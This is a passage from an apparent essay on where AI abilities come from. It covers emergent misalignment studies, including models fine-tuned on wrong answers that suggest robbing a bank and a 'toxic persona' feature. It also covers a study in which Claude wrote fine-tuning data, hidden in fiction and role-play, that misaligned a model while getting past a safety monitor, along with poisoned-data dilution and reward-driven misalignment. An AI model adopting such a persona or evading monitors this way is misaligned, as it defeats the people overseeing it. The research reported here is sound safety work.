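In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found evidence for this explanation inside the model. To check how general the effect was, they first generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned. Correct answers did not have this effect. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi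 scheme and counterfeiting.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large number of separate features, each of which is active only occasionally. Theirs had 2.1 million features, and they trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data. The search went as follows:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and picked out 1,000 features that had become more active.
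2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one, by adding the feature's direction to the model's internal activity, and looked at whether its answers became misaligned.
3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect and checked that subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.
4. To work out what each feature represented, they looked for the passages that activated it most, in WebText and in a collection of chats.

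The feature with the most control over misalignment, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Steering GPT-4o with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. The feature was more active in every misaligned model the team examined than in any aligned one. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, including one for long passages of deliberately bad advice and one for descriptions of what not to do.

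Reinforcement learning gave similar results. The wrong answers in the fine-tuning data came from a model instructed to give them, so fine-tuning might simply have taught models to copy the bad attitude expressed in those answers. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that gave higher scores to inaccurate answers. Although a score carries far less information than a written reply, o3-mini still became misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

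The misalignment is also easy to undo. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.1%, and the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. If the model had learned new values from thousands of examples, removing them would presumably take more than 120, while switching back to a familiar character might not take many.

Fine-tuning could also have produced a model that writes insecure code and is otherwise unchanged. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, show that such a solution exists, but they had to add a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions to make a model learn it. The general solution, which also produces hostile answers to unrelated questions, had a lower loss and held up better when disturbed. The hostile answers themselves never improved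 the fine-tuning loss, but something that产produces them did. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* the hostile answers, but selection *for* whatever made the model write bad code or give bad advice.

### Where the character came from

Steering shows that the toxic persona feature can control GPT-4o's behavior, but not that stories about villains created the feature. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated where such features come from in four open models. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models. When they traced these features to a million web documents from an open pretraining collection, they repeatedly found stories about villainous characters, domination and harmful agency. This gives the critic evidence linking such stories to the features, although attribution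 only estimates what removing those documents would do.

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a forum post, questions whether a character is involved, proposing instead that fine-tuning damages the restraint that post-training added. Its main evidence is that GPT-4o rated the fine-tuned model's answers as far more likely to have been written by a human than the original model's.

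Losing safety training can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it wasn't broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, just like the ordinary version. Fine-tuning might still weaken the habit of writing like an assistant, which both versions had learned.

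*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects the persona explanation and treats the effect as ordinary generalization. Models became significantly more misaligned when their training data was phrased as requests for advice, like the test questions, than when data with the same meaning asked them to complete a function. Similarly, practice with multiple-choice questions raises scores on MMLU. The paper also finds that the direction in which misaligned models tend to shift internally doesn't predict how such changes in the data's form affect their behavior.

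The format result is a good reason to distrust comparisons between datasets. Wang and colleagues' advice data had a stronger effect than their insecure code, perhaps partly because it was more similar to the test questions. But the format can't explain the educational control, in which models also completed code but stayed well behaved. A model may well draw on a familiar character, and do so more readily when a question looks like its training data.

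Some of the reported misalignment may not be emergent. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes fine-tuning a small Qwen model on several harmless, real datasets and finding emergent misalignment by the standard test. Reading the answers by hand showed that the test overestimates the effect, because it counted several kinds of response that weren't emergent misalignment.

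### Changing what models read about AI

If pretraining supplies the characters, changing the pretraining text should change how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this for one character, the AI assistant, in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text without documents that discussed AI or mentioned sinister intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

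In the test, each model was told it was an AI assistant, given a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second.

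| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling alignment and misalignment. The evidence is much stronger for self-fulfilling alignment. Training on stories of well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices by more than three-quarters, even on questions that no document had been written to match. Training on stories of misbehaving AI added only six percentage points on the matching questions and nothing on the others. Random choices would be misaligned 50% of the time, so the model trained on ordinary text had no strong inclination either way.

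The 9% figure is also partly due to practice. The researchers wrote an average of about 2,800 documents for each matching question and included multiple-choice questions in midtraining to train the models on the format. The other group of questions is a fairer test, though it comes from the same field.

Post-training reduced these differences without removing them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behavior may be easier to train out of it. A reader commenting on *Alignment Pretraining* makes a related objection to filtering,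 arguing that a model never trained on text about AI misconduct lacks the context to recognize and correct it.

These experiments found a change in behavior after a change in pretraining text, which the study of GPT-4o's features couldn't show. But they tested choices between two stated actions, so they don't show whether a model pretrained on better stories would resist fine-tuning on insecure code.

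### Judging a model by its data

A person who read Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples would correctly say that they train a model to write insecure code, but wouldn't have known from this to expect the model to become hostile. Developers who screen training data for harmful content have the same trouble predicting a model's behavior from the data's content.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic asked a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor much like the company's own. Claude could practice against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by placing the misaligned behavior in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favored Claude, and monitoring is only one of several defenses, but the result shows that data can get past a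 screening system and still change a model's behavior. The persona explanation would also lead us to look at fiction, because a story can present a character without recommending anything the character does.

What a model learns from a document can also depend on the rest of the training data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, with a prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, about the same as before training. When they mixed the same kind of examples with four times as many clean examples with an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 16%.

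Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of assigning causes. In the cheating examples, the special prompt and the programming task always occur together, and training tends to link the bad behavior to the task. The clean examples contain the task without the bad behavior, so the model links the behavior to the prompt instead. An auditor who checked only the cheating examples would have found them nearly harmless.

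The starting model also matters. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, describes research on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through generated data unrelated to the trait. This seems to work only if both models come from the same base model. In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used lists of random numbers that no model had written. They changed which animal a model named as its favorite by leaving selected numbers out of the loss. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between copies trained by the same recipe with different random starting points.

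Training on a list of random numbers can give a particular model a fondness for elephants, even though nothing in the list shows one. So "it was in the training data" can't always mean that a reader could find it there. Insecure code is a less extreme case, because people can understand the connection between a hidden flaw and a malicious author once someone points it out. In both cases, the effect of the data depends on what the model had already learned.

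Testing the finished model doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% incorrect examples, while the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when incorrect examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature gave an earlier warning than the test, but the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already seen the misconduct.

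## Tasks whose answers could not have been in the training text

Researchers can read all 6,000 examples of insecure code that Betley and colleagues used to fine-tune GPT-4o, but they can't read all the text it was pretrained on. To be sure that a task wasn't in the pretraining text, they can train a new model only on text from before the task existed. For example, a model trained on nothing written after 1930 can't have seen a program in Python, which first appeared in 1991. Researchers have to train such a vintage model from scratch, because telling a modern model to act as if it lived in the past doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

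### Learning Python from examples

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

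They then tested a series of such pairs, at different scales, on HumanEval, which asks for Python functions that fit a description. The prompt contained other randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, which were trained on web text that included code, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests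 an understanding of inverse functions.

Solving the problem within 100 attempts may show understanding, but it leaves a lot of room for luck. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). The encoding function contains three plus or minus signs, so a program that copied it and flipped one sign at random would be right a third of the time. To tell understanding from luck, we would need to know how often the model flipped the right sign and how often it flipped the others.

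Only part of this task was new to the model. It had to learn Python's notation from its prompt, but people have written about ciphers for centuries and old schoolbooks explain that subtraction undoes addition, so it was applying a familiar idea in an unfamiliar notation. Large models did something similar when they learned arbitrary codes from examples, but with Python we can argue that the notation was new without searching the training data.

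Talkie is also small by current standards. Its training took about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly one-fifteenth of GPT-3's, by the usual estimate of 6 × weights × training tokens. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. They also think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But *Time Machine Experiments*, from September 2026, still describes talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. It is too early to say whether the slow improvement at Python will continue.

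### New tests of old skills

Vintage models do much better on tasks that old text contains examples of. On language understanding and numeracy, talkie performed about as well as its modern counterpart. It was worse on general knowledge, but leaving out questions that would not have made sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the many mistakes that software makes when it turns old printed pages into text. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the software's raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. These mistakes can hardly explain the much larger gap in Python, though, since talkie learned to handle numbers from the same pages.

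Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared several vintage models with two modern ones. They included their own TypewriterLM, which they trained on books and other documents from 1700 to 1913. These are some of the base models' scores on easy science questions from ARC and on HellaSwag, where random guessing would score about 25%:

| Model | Training text | Weights | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in older English |
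|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | up to 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 | modern web | 1.5 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | modern | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% | 54.0% |

For the last column, Luo and colleagues kept questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing and had a language model rewrite them in 1800s prose, so "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie shrank from 16 points to less than 2. The rewritten set is smaller than the original, so the two columns aren't exactly comparable, but much of Qwen3-4B's apparent advantage in common sense seems to have come from familiarity with modern English.

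These results are good evidence against the view that leaked questions produce most benchmark scores. Both benchmarks date from 2018 or later, and talkie still scores about twice as high as chance. But the results don't count against the view that ordinary text teaches the tasks, because books from before 1931 explain how to cook, fish and do elementary science.

Training on relevant text doesn't guarantee the skill either. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark on representing the past, found talkie only modestly good at writing in the style of a particular decade, although talkie's training text covers the whole century from 1831 to 1930.

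Ranke-4B, a family of models by a team of economic historians, could make such comparisons more precise. The models have different cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946, so researchers could check whether an ability appears only in those whose training text includes examples of it.

### When the future leaks in

The filter used to remove modern documents from talkie's training text searched for words and phrases that didn't fit the period, but it missed some documents. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws, with some wrong dates. (The report's text attributes this answer to an earlier version with 7 billion weights, but a caption attributes it to the final model.) The final model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

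Luo and colleagues measured how common such leaks are by asking vintage models about 1,744 historical events. Their stricter standard required an answer to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while the looser one required only the information.

| Model | Events before cutoff, strict | Events before cutoff, loose | Events after cutoff, strict | Events after cutoff, loose |
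|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Even by the looser standard, the chat version could describe only about nine of the 1,025 later events. The base model's low score is weak evidence that its training text excluded later events, because it could rarely describe events from before 1931 either, and those were certainly in the text. The text may also have included later events that the model couldn't describe.

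The chat version has another source of leaks, because Levine and colleagues used one current Claude model to rate its answers during training and another to hold practice conversations with it. Willison (2026) points out in the blog post *Introducing talkie* that the chat version therefore isn't purely a product of old text. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this process. The base model is the better choice for testing untaught abilities.

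Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to particular volumes. The model had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the library's catalog can date a journal by the year it began, which makes later volumes look older than they are. For example, a collection that dated the physics journal *Annalen der Physik* by its first volume would date Einstein's papers on relativity to 1799.

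Leaks can only make a vintage model look more capable, so they don't undermine the finding that talkie is bad at Python. They matter more when a model succeeds. GPT-2 learned a little French from data that was only one part in 4,000 French, so a few misdated volumes about computing could conceivably help a vintage model to program. Leaks aren't needed to explain a one-character edit, but they would be a serious worry if a larger vintage model started to write long programs.

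### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. A developer would train a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Early attempts at tests like this have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based partly on reporting in *Nature*, describes one by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He trained a model, Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. His prompts described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and included the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity.

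The model occasionally wrote something promising, such as a suggestion that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually failed, and it seemed to imitate the language of old physics more than to understand how the phenomena were related. Even the good answer is hard to credit as a discovery, because Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier. The elevator experiment also gives the model one of Einstein's most important steps.

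Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of this kind of discovery. He distinguishes three kinds of inference:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result.
- Induction infers a rule from many cases and their results.
- Abduction proposes a new hypothesis to explain what someone has observed.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models are good at induction and rapidly getting better at deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. He argues that Einstein couldn't have reached general relativity by induction, because there was too little data to generalize from, and couldn't have deduced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly have done the deductive work if given Einstein's assumptions.

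The history supports his claim that general relativity took more than fitting data, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction can't produce such a step. Vintage models can't settle the question yet. The best of them gets barely more than half of a set of easy science questions right, so a failure at general relativity tells us little. If a stronger model succeeded, a single misdated physics journal in its training text could make the result worthless.

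### Filtering out one subject

Training a model only on text from before Python existed keeps Python out of the data, but it also excludes everything else written since, so if the model fails at a task, it is hard to tell which missing text caused the failure. Developers can instead filter one subject out of otherwise modern data and see whether the model still develops the related ability.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues withheld worked examples of arithmetic from a small model during the later part of its training, and the model did not learn arithmetic. Removing bilingual documents also greatly weakened translation.

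It can be hard to decide which text counts as being about a subject, though. Tice and colleagues trained a model on text with most discussion of AI removed, and it still chose some misaligned actions. But the training text presumably included plenty about people who lie or seek power, because a filter for text about AI doesn't remove that.

### A proof nobody had written

Nobody has written down the answer to an open problem in mathematics, so even unfiltered training text cannot contain it. In November 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in the late 2000s. The problem was well known enough that an existing proof would very likely have been noticed. Aaronson had blogged in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

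*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) states the conjecture for polynomials in n variables, each of which is 0 or 1. Suppose such a polynomial has degree d, always takes a value between 0 and 1, and has constant variance, so that its value varies from one input to another. Then, no matter how many variables there are, at least one must have an influence of at least 1/poly(d), where poly(d) is some fixed polynomial in d. A variable's influence measures how much the polynomial's value tends to change when that variable flips.

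The condition on variance is necessary. The average of a million bits is a polynomial of degree 1, and no single bit has much influence on it. But on random inputs this average is almost always very close to one half, so its variance is nearly zero and the conjecture doesn't apply.

Aaronson and Ambainis had shown that, if the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random bits with vastly fewer looks at the input than an ordinary computer needs on most inputs. Aaronson writes that most researchers already expected this limit. Quantum computers can still have large advantages on problems with special structure, such as factoring.

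*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), by the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI), describes how PSI found the proof with its own research system, which ran many copies of a non-public Anthropic model. People had previously proved only special cases of the conjecture. The proof comes with a complete version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the system studied existing results, proposed new approaches, checked intermediate reasoning and had a full proof on the third day.

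This refutes the claim that a language model can only repeat answers from its training text. It is much weaker evidence that the model had an ability nobody trained for. Outsiders can't inspect a non-public model's training data, but developers generally train on mathematics deliberately, in both midtraining and reinforcement learning. Mathematical papers and textbooks also contain enormous numbers of proofs.

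In the terms used for other abilities, this particular proof was *not demonstrated*, but proving theorems almost certainly was. It would be strange to call the ability *not intended* or *not rewarded* in a model whose developers reward correct mathematics. A vintage model wrote the decoding function by changing one sign. Any programmer could do that in seconds, but it is closer to an untaught task than the proof is.

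People can also agree that an answer is new but disagree about how original it is. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, calls this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions instead of searching by brute force. But he adds that the AI combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and he doesn't think it made a leap like Einstein's.

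In both cases, the AI also started with a precise conjecture to prove or disprove. Zahavy's argument concerns the earlier step of deciding what to assume, so neither result refutes it. A vintage model that proposed a successful new theory from observations alone would challenge the argument more directly.

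## Strategies found by reinforcement learning without human data

A vintage model was still trained on a century of human writing, even though none of it included Python. Some game-playing programs learn without human writing or records of human games. They use self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. If such a program finds a good strategy, it can't have copied it from a person.

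### Learning Go from random moves

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, started from random play in 2017 and had no human games to learn from. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned:

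1. A neural network with random weights receives a board position. It gives a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program looks ahead with 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play, favoring moves that have led to good positions so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. At the end of the line, the network evaluates the new position, and the program updates the average result of every move that led there.
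3. The program chooses moves according to how often the search visited them. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's visit counts, and its estimates get closer to the actual results.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

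The network can improve without a teacher because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search visits them 200, 1,200 and 200 times. Training then pushes the second move's probability from 0.3 toward 0.75, its share of the visits. The next search starts from this better guess and can use more of its simulations on promising lines.

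AlphaGo Zero's loss for moves has the same form as the loss in next-token prediction, but the target comes from the program's own search instead of text that people wrote. To test how much this difference matters, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

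After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games. AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the match is an imperfect test of whether human games are a handicap.

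### Standard sequences, found and dropped

Go players study joseki, sequences of moves in a corner that experts consider good for both sides. AlphaGo Zero found several of these by itself. After 47 hours of training, the one it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, which is also common among professionals. It later switched to a variation that professionals hadn't known.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Ladders, long chases that can cross the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. A program that was learning from people would probably have picked them up earlier.

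Silver and colleagues list what they gave AlphaGo Zero, including the rules, a way of scoring finished games, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. People also designed its search method. But the rules of Go don't include joseki, just as the rules of chess don't include the Sicilian Defense. DeepMind's later program MuZero reached a similar level by learning to predict the consequences of its moves instead of using the rules to look ahead.

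The best-known example of an AI inventing a strategy in Go is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. It astonished professional commentators, some of whom first took it for a mistake. The version that played it was AlphaGo Lee, and its developers had first trained its move-choosing network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it through self-play. The move may well have come from self-play and search, but it isn't an example of learning without human data.

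### An opening that people adopted

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes an earlier example, a neural network that played backgammon by estimating each player's chances and choosing the move with the best expected result. After each move, training shifted the network's earlier estimates toward its newest one, and at the end of the game, toward the actual result. At first the network played at random, and games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60.

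Given only a plain description of the board, the network reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features for important backgammon concepts.

For 30 years, experts had nearly always played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", moving a single checker to a valuable point where the opponent has a good chance of hitting it. In 1992 a backgammon magazine published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favored splitting the two checkers farthest from home instead. A few top players tried this and did well in tournaments. By 1995, slotting with these rolls had almost disappeared from tournament play.

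People copied this strategy from the program, so human examples can't explain it. But TD-Gammon did use some human knowledge, because Tesauro had added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the versions that played at master level. These features could have indicated which aspects of a position matter, but not that splitting was better than slotting.

### Hide-and-seek

The programs in the games above played well, as their developers intended. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes strategies that the developers hadn't expected. Researchers at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The agents could grab objects and lock them in place.

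The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Leaving the play area cost 10 points, and nobody scored during a preparation phase in which the seekers couldn't move. There was no reward for touching a box or a ramp. Even so, the agents learned to use both:

| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
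| None | Seekers learn to chase and hiders to run away |
| 25 million | Hiders push boxes together and lock them to make a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter |

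Each strategy gave the other team a reason to find a new one. Seekers had little use for ramps until the hiders built shelters, and hiders gained nothing by locking the ramps until the seekers started using them.

Baker and colleagues expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy, and were surprised when the seekers began to "surf" on boxes. Surfing works because a quirk in the simulation lets agents push themselves along without touching the ground, so an agent that holds the box it is standing on takes the box with it when it moves. OpenAI wrote in a post about the project that it hadn't known the environment supported some of these strategies. Surfing is a good example of emergence by Ronald and colleagues' test, because the observers had designed the world themselves and were still surprised.

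The term "tool use" may suggest a broader skill than the agents had. Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks in the same world. On three of the tasks, they learned faster and did better than agents without hide-and-seek experience. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, although they had built shelters in millions of games.

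### Rewarded without being demonstrated

Box surfing was *not demonstrated*, because the agents had no examples of play to learn from. It was also *not intended*, because the designers didn't know it was possible. But it was *rewarded* because it let seekers see hiders who would otherwise have been safe, so there was selection for it in Sober's sense. The same is true of AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences, except that DeepMind did intend the program to find good moves.

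Self-play therefore refutes the general claim that a neural network can only do what people have shown it, but it doesn't show that a network can acquire a useful strategy that training never favored. By contrast, a language model's training text often contains many demonstrations of a task that no developer specifically had in mind.

A self-play program's own games are also training data. AlphaGo Zero trained on thousands of games containing the 3-3 invasion, but only after it had started to play the invasion itself. The first examples had to come from search and chance. Silver and colleagues added random noise to the move probabilities so that the program would sometimes try moves the network rated as bad, and the dice had a similar effect in TD-Gammon.

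### Reasoning without worked solutions

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried a similar idea on a language model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to solve problems by reinforcement learning without any worked solutions. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each a score for whether the final result was correct and another for whether the model had put its reasoning and its answer in the required places. Nobody scored the reasoning itself. Training then compared each answer with the others in its group:

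advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose all the answers follow the format and 4 of the 16 are correct. The correctness rewards average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

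On the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers became much longer, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. While solving one equation, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." and then started going through the problem again.

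DeepSeek's developers influenced when some of the changes happened, although DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that the model developed by itself. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training and became common after about 8,000 steps. At step 8,200, the developers doubled the maximum length of an answer, which made both length and accuracy jump. Some of the increase in the use of "wait" may be due to this higher limit.

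DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released for general use, is weaker evidence of untaught reasoning than R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model used their versions as examples for rewriting more of it. DeepSeek then fine-tuned R1 on the results. The company says that R1's vivid style of reasoning mainly reflects these choices and doesn't show that the model has acquired humanlike intelligence.

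### What the base model could already do

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested whether the "aha moment" was new by giving DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions. The model already produced a fair number of self-corrections before any reinforcement learning. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again," which looks a lot like something from an internet forum.

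R1-Zero corrected itself more often than the base model did, but Liu and colleagues found that answers with more self-correction weren't necessarily more accurate. They also found a flaw in the usual version of the training method that could make wrong answers longer, because the method divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would in one of 1,000 tokens.

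Some apparent gains from reinforcement learning may also come from undoing the effects of a bad prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular starting point for attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when Liu and colleagues gave it the bare questions. With DeepSeek's prompt, it scored almost zero. A model trained from that low score could improve greatly just by recovering abilities it already had. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math had also included questions with answers in its pretraining data, so the model had some training in answering questions before reinforcement learning began.

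A model's "aha" exclamations may matter less than its ability to check its own work. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions another attempt to reproduce R1-Zero, in which the model learned complex self-correction but didn't use the humanlike exclamations. A model can apparently learn to correct itself without learning the exclamations, which are easy to find in human text.

DeepSeek's own paper supports much of this objection. DeepSeek says the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In DeepSeek's account, pretraining let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then picked out the good ones.

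### One attempt or hundreds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to measure how much reinforcement learning adds. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, as in the test of talkie's Python. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k shows which problems a model can solve at all. The two can rank models in opposite orders, as in this imaginary test with two problems:

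| Model | Problem A, each attempt | Problem B, each attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning has made this model far more useful, but it has also lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. An original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, than its trained version did when each had 128 attempts. The pattern also appeared in programming and in questions about images.

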